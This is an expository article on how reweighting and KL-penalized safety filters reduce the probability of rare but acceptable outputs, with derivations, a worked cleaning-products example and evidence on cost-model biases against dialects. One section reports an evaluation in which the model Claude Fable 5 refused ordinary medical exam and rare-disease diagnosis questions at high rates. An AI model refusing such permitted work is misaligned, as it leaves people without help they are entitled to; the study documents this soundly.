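# Coverage of rare acceptable outputs when generative models are filtered by reweighting

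## What is a reweighting filter, and which rare outputs are at stake?

A reweighting filter makes a generative model less likely to produce unsafe outputs. A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a program that produces text, images or plans at random, some far more often than others. The filter uses a second trained model to score how dangerous each possible output is, and makes outputs with bad scores less probable. A single number sets how strongly the filter lowers their probability.

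The scores are estimates, and a legitimate answer that looks odd can score badly. If the generative model rarely gave that answer before filtering, a strong filter can make it so unlikely that hardly any user will see it. Few published experiments measure this loss for filters that use safety scores. Much of the closest evidence concerns filters that keep correct answers in mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and some comes from robotics, so the filter's purpose matters when interpreting each result.

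### Outputs as a distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every candidate for the next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that such a model is therefore both a sampler, which produces texts, and a probability distribution, which assigns each text a probability. Many distributions don't come with a sampler. For example, we can define a filtered distribution in one line and still have no efficient way to draw texts from it.

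The base model is the generative model before filtering, and $p(y)$ is the probability that it produces output $y$. This probability depends on the user's prompt, but we omit the prompt from the notation when it is fixed.

An output is acceptable if a correct application of the safety standard would allow it, whatever its score. The size of the acceptable set therefore depends on the standard. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) labels as unsafe any response containing information that could assist malicious use, regardless of the user's intent. A standard that considered who is asking and why would allow more responses. Some disputes about whether a filter loses acceptable outputs are disputes about the standard, so it helps to settle the standard first.

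With a perfect test for acceptability, the best filter would be simple: delete everything unacceptable and rescale the rest. The result is the ideal filtered model,

$$p^*(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/P_{\text{acc}} & \text{if } y \text{ is acceptable} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $P_{\text{acc}}$ is the total base probability of all acceptable outputs. Two acceptable answers that stood at ten to one before filtering still stand at ten to one afterwards.

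Why this distribution and no other? Kim and colleagues observe that a model which repeats one permitted sentence for ever also satisfies the constraint. They therefore add a second demand, that the filter distort the base model as little as possible, and $p^*$ is the only distribution that meets both. They measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(s \,\|\, t) = \sum_y s(y)\,\log\frac{s(y)}{t(y)}.$$

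Among all distributions $s$ that never produce an unacceptable output, $p^*$ has the smallest $D_{\text{KL}}(s\,\|\,p)$. KL divergence is asymmetric, so its direction will matter when a developer fits a model $m$ to a target $t$. The forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(t\,\|\,m)$, penalizes $m$ for missing outputs that $t$ produces. The reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,t)$, penalizes $m$ for producing outputs that $t$ never produces.

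The distribution $p^*$ does nothing special for rare answers. Unless the base model is mostly unsafe, an acceptable answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance before filtering is only slightly more likely afterward. The complaint against real filters is that they make such an answer much less likely than $p^*$ does.

### The learned cost and the weight

Developers have no perfect test for acceptability, so they use a learned cost, $c(y)$, which is a score from a model trained to rate unsafe outputs high and acceptable ones low. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, built such a model for a language model's answers. Crowdworkers first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked two answers to the same prompt for harmlessness, separately from helpfulness. The cost model was trained on both the safety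 labels and the harmlessness rankings. One part of its training objective pushed the score of the more harmful answer in a pair above that of the less harmful one, and the other part pushed the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it.

The cost can also come from labels alone. Pandit and colleagues train a classifier on safe and unsafe examples and use its output, a number between 0 and 1, as the cost. A developer can also use comparisons alone, as is usual for the reward models that score chat assistants' answers in training. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes how annotators pick the better of two responses and training adjusts the scores until the difference between them predicts the choice. Because training uses only this difference, comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale.

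The filter turns the cost into a weight, $e^{-\lambda c(y)}$, and multiplies. The reweighted distribution is

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the filter strength. At $\lambda = 0$ every weight is 1 and nothing changes. At $\lambda = 1$ each extra unit of cost cuts the weight to about 37% of what it was, and at $\lambda = 3$ to about 5%. Korbak writes the same distribution with a reward $r$ and a temperature $\beta$, as $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$; setting $r = -c$ and $\beta = 1/\lambda$ translates one into the other. (Dai and colleagues also multiply their cost by a $\lambda$, but their training procedure keeps adjusting it as it goes.)

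$Z$ is there to make the probabilities add up to one. It equals the average weight of an output drawn from the base model, and for text nobody can compute it exactly. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, worked with a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, which makes a sum of roughly $10^{188}$ terms. Comparing two outputs does not require it, because it cancels:

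$$\frac{q(y)}{q(y')} = \frac{p(y)}{p(y')}\; e^{-\lambda\,(c(y) - c(y'))}.$$

Adding the same constant to every cost also cancels out. Training a cost on comparisons leaves its zero point undetermined, but this doesn't affect the reweighting, at least for a fixed prompt. The zero point does matter if someone discards every output above a particular cost.

A filter that draws such a line is a hard filter: each output gets weight 1 or 0. $Z$ is then the share of base-model draws that pass. With a perfect test, a hard filter gives exactly $p^*$, whereas with a learned cost it gives the base model restricted to outputs that score below the line. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove that exponential weights turn into a hard filter as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, or equivalently as $\lambda$ grows without limit. But their score comes from a checker that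 only marks answers right or wrong, so the result does not carry over to a graded safety cost, which can rate one acceptable answer worse than another.

The system can apply the weights at sampling time, drawing candidates from the base model and using the weights to choose which one to return. Developers can also apply them in training, adjusting the model's parameters until its outputs roughly follow $q$.

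The retention ratio $q(y)/p^*(y)$ measures the harm to an acceptable output by the share of its ideal probability that it keeps. At a ratio of 0.1, users see the output a tenth as often as they would under the ideal filter. An acceptable output that the filter treats as unsafe is a false positive, and with graded weights an output can be a false positive to a greater or lesser degree. Tail coverage is the extent to which the filtered system still produces the rare acceptable outputs within a stated number of draws. A related measure in research on reasoning is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct (or, for a safety filter, acceptable). Kruszewski and colleagues use pass@1 for precision and pass@256 for coverage.

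### Which rare answers are worth keeping

Any particular paragraph, even a bland refusal, has a tiny probability under a language model, so it makes little sense to call single texts rare. Rarity is usually a more useful description of a class of texts, such as all replies to a question that take a certain approach or use a certain register. A rare acceptable output is an acceptable output, or class of them, with low probability under the base model.

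One kind of rare acceptable output is a clinical answer in blunt terms, such as a sexual-health nurse's explanation in the words patients use. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of the filters that developers apply to training text and the guardrails they put around finished models, covers a blocklist that removes any text containing one of its sexual terms, regardless of context. It also cites Dodge and colleagues, who documented in 2021 that such lists suppress the writing of sex educators and harmless mentions of body parts. A blocklist on training data differs from a reweighting filter, but the two could compound. Removing the text would make such answers rarer in the base model, and a reweighting filter that penalizes the same words would then make them rarer still.

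A reply in a minority dialect is in a similar position. African American Language is a variety of English that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a paper on biases against the dialect in reward models, reports that it is underrepresented in common language-processing models and datasets. A base model trained on little text in a dialect will probably produce little of it unprompted, and a scoring model with the same gap in its training data has little basis for judging what does appear.

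Unusual correct solutions are also at stake. Kruszewski and colleagues train models to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically, and they note that harder theorems may be solvable only through rare derivations. Their filter is for reasoning, but the case is relevant to safety because an improbable answer is sometimes the only one that works. It offers no evidence about scoring errors, since the checker does not penalize valid proofs for being unusual.

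An output is rare here if the model is unlikely to give it in response to a particular prompt, regardless of how often users send that prompt. Few people ask about inherited metabolic disorders, for example, but given the list of symptoms, the right diagnosis may well be the model's most probable answer. A very common question can also have a good answer that the model almost never gives.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) is mostly about rare or specialised requests. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 refused questions in two medical test sets at rates well above the session average of under 5% that Anthropic reports. In RareBench, it most often refused standard presentations of inborn metabolic disease, which can be diagnosed from a routine list of symptoms. In MedQA, it refused ordinary exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology. The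 evaluators could not tell from outside whether Anthropic's documented biology and chemistry classifier caused the refusals. Because the expected answers are textbook ones, the study provides little evidence about rare outputs, but it is a good reason to distrust averages, since a low overall refusal rate can occur alongside a much higher one on a small group of legitimate questions.

### Where the method comes from

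The goal of the early work on learned weights was to make generated samples look more like the data, not to make them safer. In *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell real items from generated ones. If the classifier gives an item probability $d$ of being real, the item's weight is the odds $d/(1-d)$, times a constant for the relative sizes of the two datasets. With a perfect classifier, this weight equals the true probability divided by the model's probability, and the reweighted model reproduces the data distribution exactly. Microsoft's *Are all samples created equal?* explains this in plain language. Real classifiers are imperfect, and on a standard set of small images, the correction reduced bias, averaged over common quality measures, by about 23% for one model and 13%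 for another.

They could also raise each weight to a power $\alpha$, where 0 gives no correction and 1 gives the full correction. If the original weight is $e^{-c}$, the new weight is $e^{-\alpha c}$, so $\alpha$ is the filter strength. Another practical adjustment was to set a minimum weight. Generated images often have telltale flaws that make the classifier very confident, and the resulting tiny weights made estimates noisy.

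A weight that estimates the ratio of an output's probability in the data to its probability under the model can lower the probability of a rare output, but it can also raise it if the model produces that output less often than it appears in the data. Safety filtering differs because a safety cost contains no information about how common an output should be.

Deng and colleagues applied the idea to text by multiplying a language model's probabilities by $e^{-E(y)}$, where $E$ comes from a classifier that separates human writing from the model's own. They trace the formula to Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2001, well before the 2019 work. Deng and colleagues still aimed for realism, but Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, used reweighting to control what a model writes. A developer could require, for example, that every text be about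 sports and that half of them mention a female character. Khalifa and colleagues used weights of 1 and 0 for requirements that every text had to meet and exponential weights for those that only a proportion had to meet, then trained a model to approximate the reweighted distribution.

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning on human feedback, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. Korbak shows that the optimum of this objective is exactly the exponentially reweighted distribution. Much ordinary safety training therefore aims at a $q$ of this form, even where nobody calls it a filter.

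### A worked example with four answers

Suppose someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the base model can give only four answers. The numbers are invented, and each letter can stand for a class of texts with the same cost.

| Output | Content | Base probability $p$ | Learned cost $c$ | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The usual short warning | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| B | A fuller warning that names the products | 0.10 | 0.5 | Yes |
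| R | A toxicologist's blunt account of the gas and its effects on the body | 0.01 | 2 | Yes |
| U | Instructions for producing the gas to hurt someone | 0.09 | 4 | No |

This function gives all three acceptable answers a lower cost than the unsafe one, so it would pass a test that checked only whether safe answers rank below unsafe ones. But it gives R a cost of two units, presumably because of its vocabulary, whereas a cost based only on acceptability would be the same for A, B and R. R is also the least likely of the four answers before filtering, with a probability of 1%, compared with 9% for U.

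## What does exact reweighting do to a rare acceptable output?

If the filter samples exactly from $q$, we can calculate the probability of the toxicologist's blunt answer, R, from the base probabilities, the costs and the filter strength alone.

### The odds rule

Because $Z$ cancels when we compare two outputs, reweighting multiplies the base odds of $y$ against $y'$ by $e^{-\lambda\,(c(y)-c(y'))}$. If $c(y) = c(y')$, the odds are unchanged at any filter strength $\lambda$. If $c(y)$ is two units higher than $c(y')$, the odds fall by a factor of $e^{2\lambda}$, which is about 7 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 55 at $\lambda = 2$.

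Small reward gaps can therefore greatly change the relative probabilities of two outputs. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) take a reward gap of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The exponent is then 100, so the probability of the better-scoring output relative to the other grows by a factor of more than $10^{43}$. The paper is about fine-tuning in general, including for reasoning, not safety filters. The same arithmetic applies to any cost, but the size of the gap depends on how a particular safety model scores acceptable answers.

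The rule has no built-in bias against rare outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has two good answers, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1.0 but only about 15% of the first one's base probability. The rule predicts that the two become equally likely at a temperature of about 0.132. When they optimized a policy at different temperatures, the more common answer was more likely at 0.15 and the rarer one at 0.10. A rare answer gains on its rivals if its reward is higher than theirs, but R's reward is lower.

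### How much of its ideal probability an output keeps

The odds rule compares two outputs under the same filter. For the retention ratio of a single acceptable output, substitute the definitions of $q$ and $p^*$:

$$\frac{q(y)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{p(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)}/Z}{p(y)/P_{\text{acc}}} = e^{-\lambda c(y)}\,\frac{P_{\text{acc}}}{Z}.$$

When unsafe outputs contribute little to $Z$, $Z/P_{\text{acc}}$ is roughly the average weight of an acceptable output, so the ratio compares one output's weight with that average. An acceptable output loses probability when its cost is appreciably higher than that of the acceptable outputs the model usually gives. This is true even if its cost is low in absolute terms or every unsafe output has a higher cost.

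The same cost reduces a rare output's probability more than a common one's. The output's own base probability cancels from the formula, but a common output makes up much of $Z$. In the cleaning-products example at $\lambda = 1$, R has a cost of 2 and keeps 14% of its ideal probability. If we swap the costs, so that the usual short warning, A, has a cost of 2 and R has a cost of 0, A keeps 68% because its low weight also lowers $Z$. The change in $Z$ therefore partly offsets a scoring error on a common output but barely offsets the same error on a rare one.

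### The four answers after filtering

Suppose the cost is perfect, with 0 for each of the three acceptable answers (A, B and R) and 4 for the unsafe one (U). At $\lambda = 1$, the probability of R rises from 0.010 to about 0.011. Reweighting divides the probability that U loses among A, B and R in proportion to their original probabilities.

The learned costs (0 for A, 0.5 for B, 2 for R and 4 for U) give a different result:

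| Output | Base model $p$ | Ideal filter $p^*$ | $q$ at $\lambda = 1$ | $q$ at $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual short warning | 0.80 | 0.879 | 0.926 | 0.956 |
| B: fuller warning | 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.070 | 0.044 |
| R: toxicologist's account | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.0016 | 0.00022 |
| U: harmful instructions | 0.09 | 0 | 0.0019 | 0.000036 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the filter cuts the unsafe answer from 9% to about 0.2%, and 99.8% of what users see is acceptable. That is a success by most ordinary standards, but R keeps only 14% of its ideal probability and B keeps 64%. A rises slightly above its ideal share because it gains some of the probability the other answers lose. At $\lambda = 2$, R keeps about 2% of its ideal probability.

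At $\lambda = 1$ the filtered model is still more likely to produce the harmful instructions (U) than the toxicologist's account (R). The learned cost ranks the two correctly, but U began with nine times the probability of R, and a cost gap of two units reduces that ratio by a factor of only 7.4. A developer who finds a 0.2% chance of U too dangerous will want a stronger filter, which will also make R less likely.

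Tail coverage depends on the number of draws, so it helps to convert these probabilities. If each draw is independent and produces R with probability $q(R)$, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-q(R))} \approx \frac{3}{q(R)}.$$

That is about 270 draws under the ideal filter. With the learned costs, it is about 1,900 at $\lambda = 1$ and about 13,700 at $\lambda = 2$. A person who asks once could never count on getting R. Someone who samples a few hundred answers to look for unusual ones would probably find R under the ideal filter, but probably not at $\lambda = 2$.

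### Why penalized training has the same optimum

The exponential weight may look like an arbitrary choice, but $q$ is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In terms of cost, that training looks for the model $m$ that minimizes

$$L(m) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim m}[c(y)] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,p).$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best model produces only the output with the highest reward, or only the outputs that tie for it. They stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the training procedure explored every possible text, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

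With the penalty, the solution follows from substituting the definition of $q$ into a KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,q) = D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,p) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim m}[c(y)] + \log Z.$$

The first two terms on the right are $\lambda L(m)$, so

$$L(m) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(D_{\text{KL}}(m\,\|\,q) - \log Z\right).$$

$\log Z$ does not depend on $m$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the unique minimum is at $m = q$.

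In the Bayesian reading that Korbak and colleagues prefer, the base model is a prior, the weight $e^{-\lambda c(y)}$ is evidence and $q$ is the posterior. They see one advantage of this view as separating the choice of a wrong target from the failure to approximate it. R's losses in the table come entirely from the target, so better optimization would reproduce them more faithfully.

The penalty for departing from the base model lets R lose so much because KL divergence is an average, and rare outputs barely affect it. Deleting R from the base model and rescaling the rest gives a divergence of $-\log 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). Deleting A in the same way gives about 1.6 nats, so the penalty protects the common answer much more strongly than the rare one.

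It does stop R from vanishing. As an output's probability approaches zero, the penalty per unit of probability removed grows without limit, so eventually the penalty for removing more exceeds the reduction in cost. The exponential weight also keeps R from vanishing, because $e^{-\lambda c}$ is positive for any finite $c$.

### The closest fully acceptable distribution

The proof that $p^*$ is the fully acceptable distribution closest to the base model takes only a few lines in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026). Let $s$ be any distribution that produces only acceptable outputs. On those outputs $p(y) = P_{\text{acc}}\,p^*(y)$, and therefore

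$$D_{\text{KL}}(s\,\|\,p) = D_{\text{KL}}(s\,\|\,p^*) + \log\frac{1}{P_{\text{acc}}}.$$

The last term is the same for every $s$, so the minimum is at $s = p^*$.

In the example, the KL divergence from the base model is 0.094 nats for the ideal filter $p^*$, 0.223 nats for a filter that always gives A, and 0.105 nats for a filter that drops both U and R but keeps A and B in proportion. Dropping R along with U therefore adds only about 0.011 nats. For an acceptable class with one chance in a million, the difference would be about a millionth of a nat. A low KL divergence is thus poor evidence that rare answers have survived.

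### When the cost is only 0 or 1

Now let the cost be binary and correct: 0 for every acceptable output and 1 for every unacceptable one. All acceptable outputs then have the same weight, and the retention ratio is the same for each of them:

$$\frac{q(y)}{p^*(y)} = \frac{P_{\text{acc}}}{P_{\text{acc}} + (1-P_{\text{acc}})\,e^{-\lambda}}.$$

With the example's base probabilities, this is 0.965 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.9993 at $\lambda = 5$. A stronger filter raises R's probability because it takes probability only from U.

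Dymetman works out the limit as $\lambda$ grows. His setting is reasoning, with a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong, and the result applies to a safety filter only if its yes-or-no labels are right. The probability of each output under $q$ approaches its probability under $p^*$. So does the distribution as a whole, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues had already proved those two parts. Dymetman adds that the forward KL goes to zero as well:

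$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,q) = \log\left(1 + \frac{1-P_{\text{acc}}}{P_{\text{acc}}}\,e^{-\lambda}\right) \longrightarrow 0.$$

The reverse KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, is infinite at every finite $\lambda$, even at $\lambda = 5$, where the two distributions differ by less than 0.0007 in total variation. The unsafe answer contributes the term $q(U)\log(q(U)/p^*(U))$, which is infinite because $q(U)$ is positive, however small, and $p^*(U)$ is zero.

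The reverse KL to $p^*$ can be infinite even when $q$ is close to $p^*$, so it cannot rank imperfect filters. It is infinite both for a model that gives harmful instructions half the time and for one that does so once in a billion answers. Dymetman notes that standard language models give every text some probability, so their reverse KL is always infinite if some texts are unacceptable. The forward KL avoids this problem because it sums only over outputs that $p^*$ can produce.

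This analysis assumes that all acceptable outputs have the same cost. For graded rewards, Dymetman gives the corresponding limit. If some outputs attain the best possible score, $q$ approaches the base model restricted to those outputs. Under the learned costs in the table, only A has the best score, so a very strong filter would produce almost only A and nearly eliminate even B, the fuller warning that names the products. Similarly, if a binary classifier wrongly marks R as unsafe, R disappears in the limit while A and B keep their original proportions.

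### Is the optimum itself collapsed?

Mode collapse occurs when a model comes to produce only a few kinds of output. Researchers disagree about whether the KL-penalized objective causes it. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues say the objective causes collapse by design. Both groups start from the same formula for the optimum, so their disagreement is largely about what counts as collapse.

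GX-Chen and colleagues informally call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward samples have high probability. The optimum can fail to be multimodal in two ways. If good answers have slightly different rewards and the penalty is weak, the exponential weighting puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring ones. If good answers have exactly equal rewards, the optimum keeps their relative probabilities from the base model, so an answer that was rare relative to the others stays that way whatever the penalty.

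For a safety filter, the exponential effect is a defect of a graded cost, because the filter treats differences among acceptable answers as differences in danger. This is what happened to R in the table. The persistence of base odds, however, is intended, since the ideal filter $p^*$ is supposed to preserve them. R has a probability of 0.011 under $p^*$, so the ideal filter also fails the multimodal standard. Someone who wants every good answer to be about equally likely may reasonably object to that, but the objection is to the base model's proportions, not to a loss caused by the filter. To make R as likely as A, the cost would have to favor R by $\log(80)/\lambda$, or about 4.4 units at $\lambda = 1$.

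The 2025 abstract says that common settings tend to specify "unimodal" targets. In the conference version, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) say instead that the targets tend to concentrate on a single high-reward region. When rewards are equal, this concentration occurs only if the base model already strongly favors one region. If the base model splits its correct answers evenly between two approaches, the optimum does too.

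In one of their experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for a correctly formatted answer of either kind and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended with the model producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model favored. But by the odds rule, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2. Unless the base model almost never said 2, a run that stops producing it has gone past the optimum. A run that settled on 2 would have reversed the base model's preference, which the optimum preserves. The collapse therefore looks like a result of how training proceeds, and is little evidence about the optimum itself.

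By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a theorem in an appendix to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The paper trains one model to introduce errors into mathematical solutions and another to catch them, with a KL penalty on each. If the original model gives every output a positive probability (full support), then so does the optimum, because a positive number times an exponential is positive. Juneja and colleagues conclude from this that the model cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

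The theorem is correct, but it proves much less than the word "prevents" suggests. At $\lambda = 10$, the learned costs would leave R with a probability of about 2.6 in 100 billion, so it would take more than 100 billion draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The distribution still has full support, but that only rules out a probability of exactly zero, which no user could distinguish from R's probability here. Juneja and colleagues remark that the optimum concentrates near the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty weight goes to zero.

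*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a position between the two. It attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward term and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. This account fits the graded costs in the example, where a stronger filter removes more of both U and R. It fits less well when the cost is binary and correct, because the exact optimum then preserves the relative odds of acceptable answers at every filter strength without tuning.

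Reversing the direction of the penalty does not settle the matter either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the objective penalizes $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)$ instead, the optimum is no longer an exponential reweighting. In terms of cost, it is

$$m(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\lambda\,(\Lambda + c(y))},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one (assuming that the base model can already produce every output). Equal costs still preserve the base odds. Unequal costs now divide an output's probability by something that grows in a straight line with the cost, which is far gentler. With the learned costs and $\lambda = 2$, R would have a probability of about 0.0021, nearly ten times what exponential reweighting leaves it. But U would have about 0.010, so roughly one answer in a hundred would still be instructions for hurting someone.

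## When does a learned cost penalise rare acceptable outputs?

The toxicologist's account lost most of its probability because the learned cost rated it two units worse than the usual warning. Real cost models make such errors for several reasons, and more data removes only some of the errors.

### From a scoring error to a lost answer

Suppose an acceptable output ought to have cost $c_0$ and the cost model gives it $c_0 + e$. Its weight becomes

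$$\exp(-\lambda(c_0 + e)) = \exp(-\lambda c_0)\,\exp(-\lambda e),$$

so the error multiplies the weight by $\exp(-\lambda e)$. On a cost that runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.3 sounds tolerable. At $\lambda = 10$ it leaves the output with 5% of the weight it should have, and at $\lambda = 20$ with about 0.25%.

The damage depends on how much larger the error is for the rare answer than for the usual acceptable ones. A class disappears when its members share an error in the same direction, but random scatter within the class doesn't hurt it as a whole. If half the possible phrasings of the toxicologist's account have an error of +1 and half have an error of −1, their average weight at $\lambda = 1$ goes up by 54%, because one half gains more weight than the other loses.

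### Few labeled examples

A cost model with few training examples of a class scores texts in that class mostly by their resemblance to texts outside it. The scores can be too high or too low, but texts in the class resemble each other, so the model tends to make the same error on them.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, measured the effect in filters that screen text prompts for image generators. They started with 4,616 prompts in Standard American English, 2,400 of them harmless, and had a language model rewrite each one in five other English dialects. They then trained the same small classifier on sets of equal size with different proportions of dialect prompts. With no dialect prompts in training, accuracy averaged 95% but was 68% for the worst combination of dialect and label. The false-positive rate on a dialect differed from the standard-English rate by an average of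 11.5 percentage points, although this varied a lot between training runs. With 1% dialect prompts in training, or about 40 prompts judging by the size of the dataset, the gap was about 0.1 points.

This is probably too encouraging. The harmless prompts came from captions of everyday photographs and the harmful ones from a collection of risky prompts, so they were easy to tell apart once the classifier had been trained on a little dialect. A class close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, like the toxicologist's account, would presumably need many more examples.

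### Surface features shared with unsafe outputs

A toxicologist's description of what a gas does to the lungs shares many words with instructions for poisoning a neighbor. If those words occur mostly in unsafe training examples, a classifier can reduce its training error by relying on them, and it then assigns both texts a high cost.

Kim, Choi and Kim also tested existing filters, including NSFW-T, an open-source classifier. It flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American Vernacular English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its toxicity score for a request for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the request was in African American Vernacular English. But its false-positive rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell by 7.5 points for Jamaican English, so nonstandard English in general can't be the cause.

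To check this, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, on a numerical measure of similarity. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a point, so particular features of the two penalized dialects seem to be responsible. However, the dialect text is machine-written, and the researchers don't claim that it represents how any community writes.

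Writing systems can have the same effect. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) trains a multilingual safety classifier partly on data designed to stop non-Latin script from raising the unsafe score by itself.

The names of minority groups used to be a standard example of a misleading feature, but newer classifiers may handle them better. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates, each with the same wording for seven groups. When only the group's name changed, most of the differences in false positives disappeared. The remaining differences came largely from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves and which the test suite includes only for some groups. The suite is public, so the models may have seen it in training.

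In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) think that a reclaimed slur is generally unacceptable in a model's output, because a language model has no identity and so doesn't belong to the group. Under that standard, a high cost for the slur is not an error, at least when a model is the speaker.

### Annotators' habits

More labels don't help if annotators keep making the same mistake, because the cost model then learns the mistake more precisely. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues trained models on widely used hate-speech datasets. The models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. When the researchers told annotators the probable dialect of a tweet, the annotators became significantly less likely to call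 it offensive, so part of the error was in the labels. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Such labels raise the learned cost of acceptable text in African American English and lower the cost of unacceptable anti-Black text.

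Workers' habits can affect rankings even more. In harmlessness rankings like those of Dai and colleagues, both answers in a pair can be harmless. A worker who finds blunt language unpleasant will probably rank the blunt answer second, which raises its cost. A graded cost can therefore separate B and R from A even if nobody labels B or R unsafe.

### Unfamiliarity scored as danger

A misleading word or a biased label can affect common outputs as well as rare ones. A cost that partly measures unfamiliarity penalizes rarity itself. Suppose the cost is a correct part, $c_0(y)$, plus $\kappa$ times the output's surprise under the base model, $-\log p(y)$. Then

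$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,\exp(-\lambda c_0(y))\,\exp(\lambda\kappa \log p(y)) = p(y)^{1+\lambda\kappa}\,\exp(-\lambda c_0(y)).$$

The filter now raises the base probabilities to a power above 1, which widens every gap between common and rare answers. Before filtering, the usual warning in the cleaning-products example is 80 times as likely as the toxicologist's account. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, filtering makes it about 716 times as likely, even if the correct part of the cost is the same for both.

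The evidence here includes no published measurement of $\kappa$ for a safety cost, but some scoring models do favor familiar outputs. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models overvalued frequent tokens. They also gave low scores to references to some identity groups, which the researchers suggest may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. In one model, "pathologist" was among the lowest-scoring tokens at −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31, which seems to reflect the word's associations more than its unfamiliarity. The study tested general reward models on one-word answers, so it shows only that such a bias can occur.

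The typo test in *Not Safe for All* offers more direct evidence. LatentGuard, another prompt filter, flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts in standard English, and typos alone raised that rate by 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points. For three of the five dialects, the matched typos raised the rate more than the dialect did. Kim, Choi and Kim conclude that general unfamiliarity doesn't explain the dialect penalty. Their conclusion holds for NSFW-T, but unfamiliarity looks like a good explanation for LatentGuard's false positives.

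It may also explain some of reward models' apparent bias against dialect. *Rejected Dialects* compares the scores that 17 models gave to White Mainstream English and African American Language. When software rules produced the dialect text, all 17 scored the mainstream version higher. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written the dialect text, 11 of the 17 gave the dialect version the higher average score, though two of those differences were not statistically significant. Speakers of the dialect had rated text from one set of the rules as only moderately natural. The lower scores for rule-generated dialect may therefore be partly due to unnatural text, but the human-written pairs also had no prompt, so the two comparisons differ in more than how the dialect text was produced.

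### Miscalibrated scores

A score is calibrated if it matches the fraction of texts with that score that are unsafe. For example, 70% of the texts that score 0.7 should be unsafe. Calibration depends on the mix of texts, which a filter changes, so a score that was calibrated before filtering may not be calibrated afterwards.

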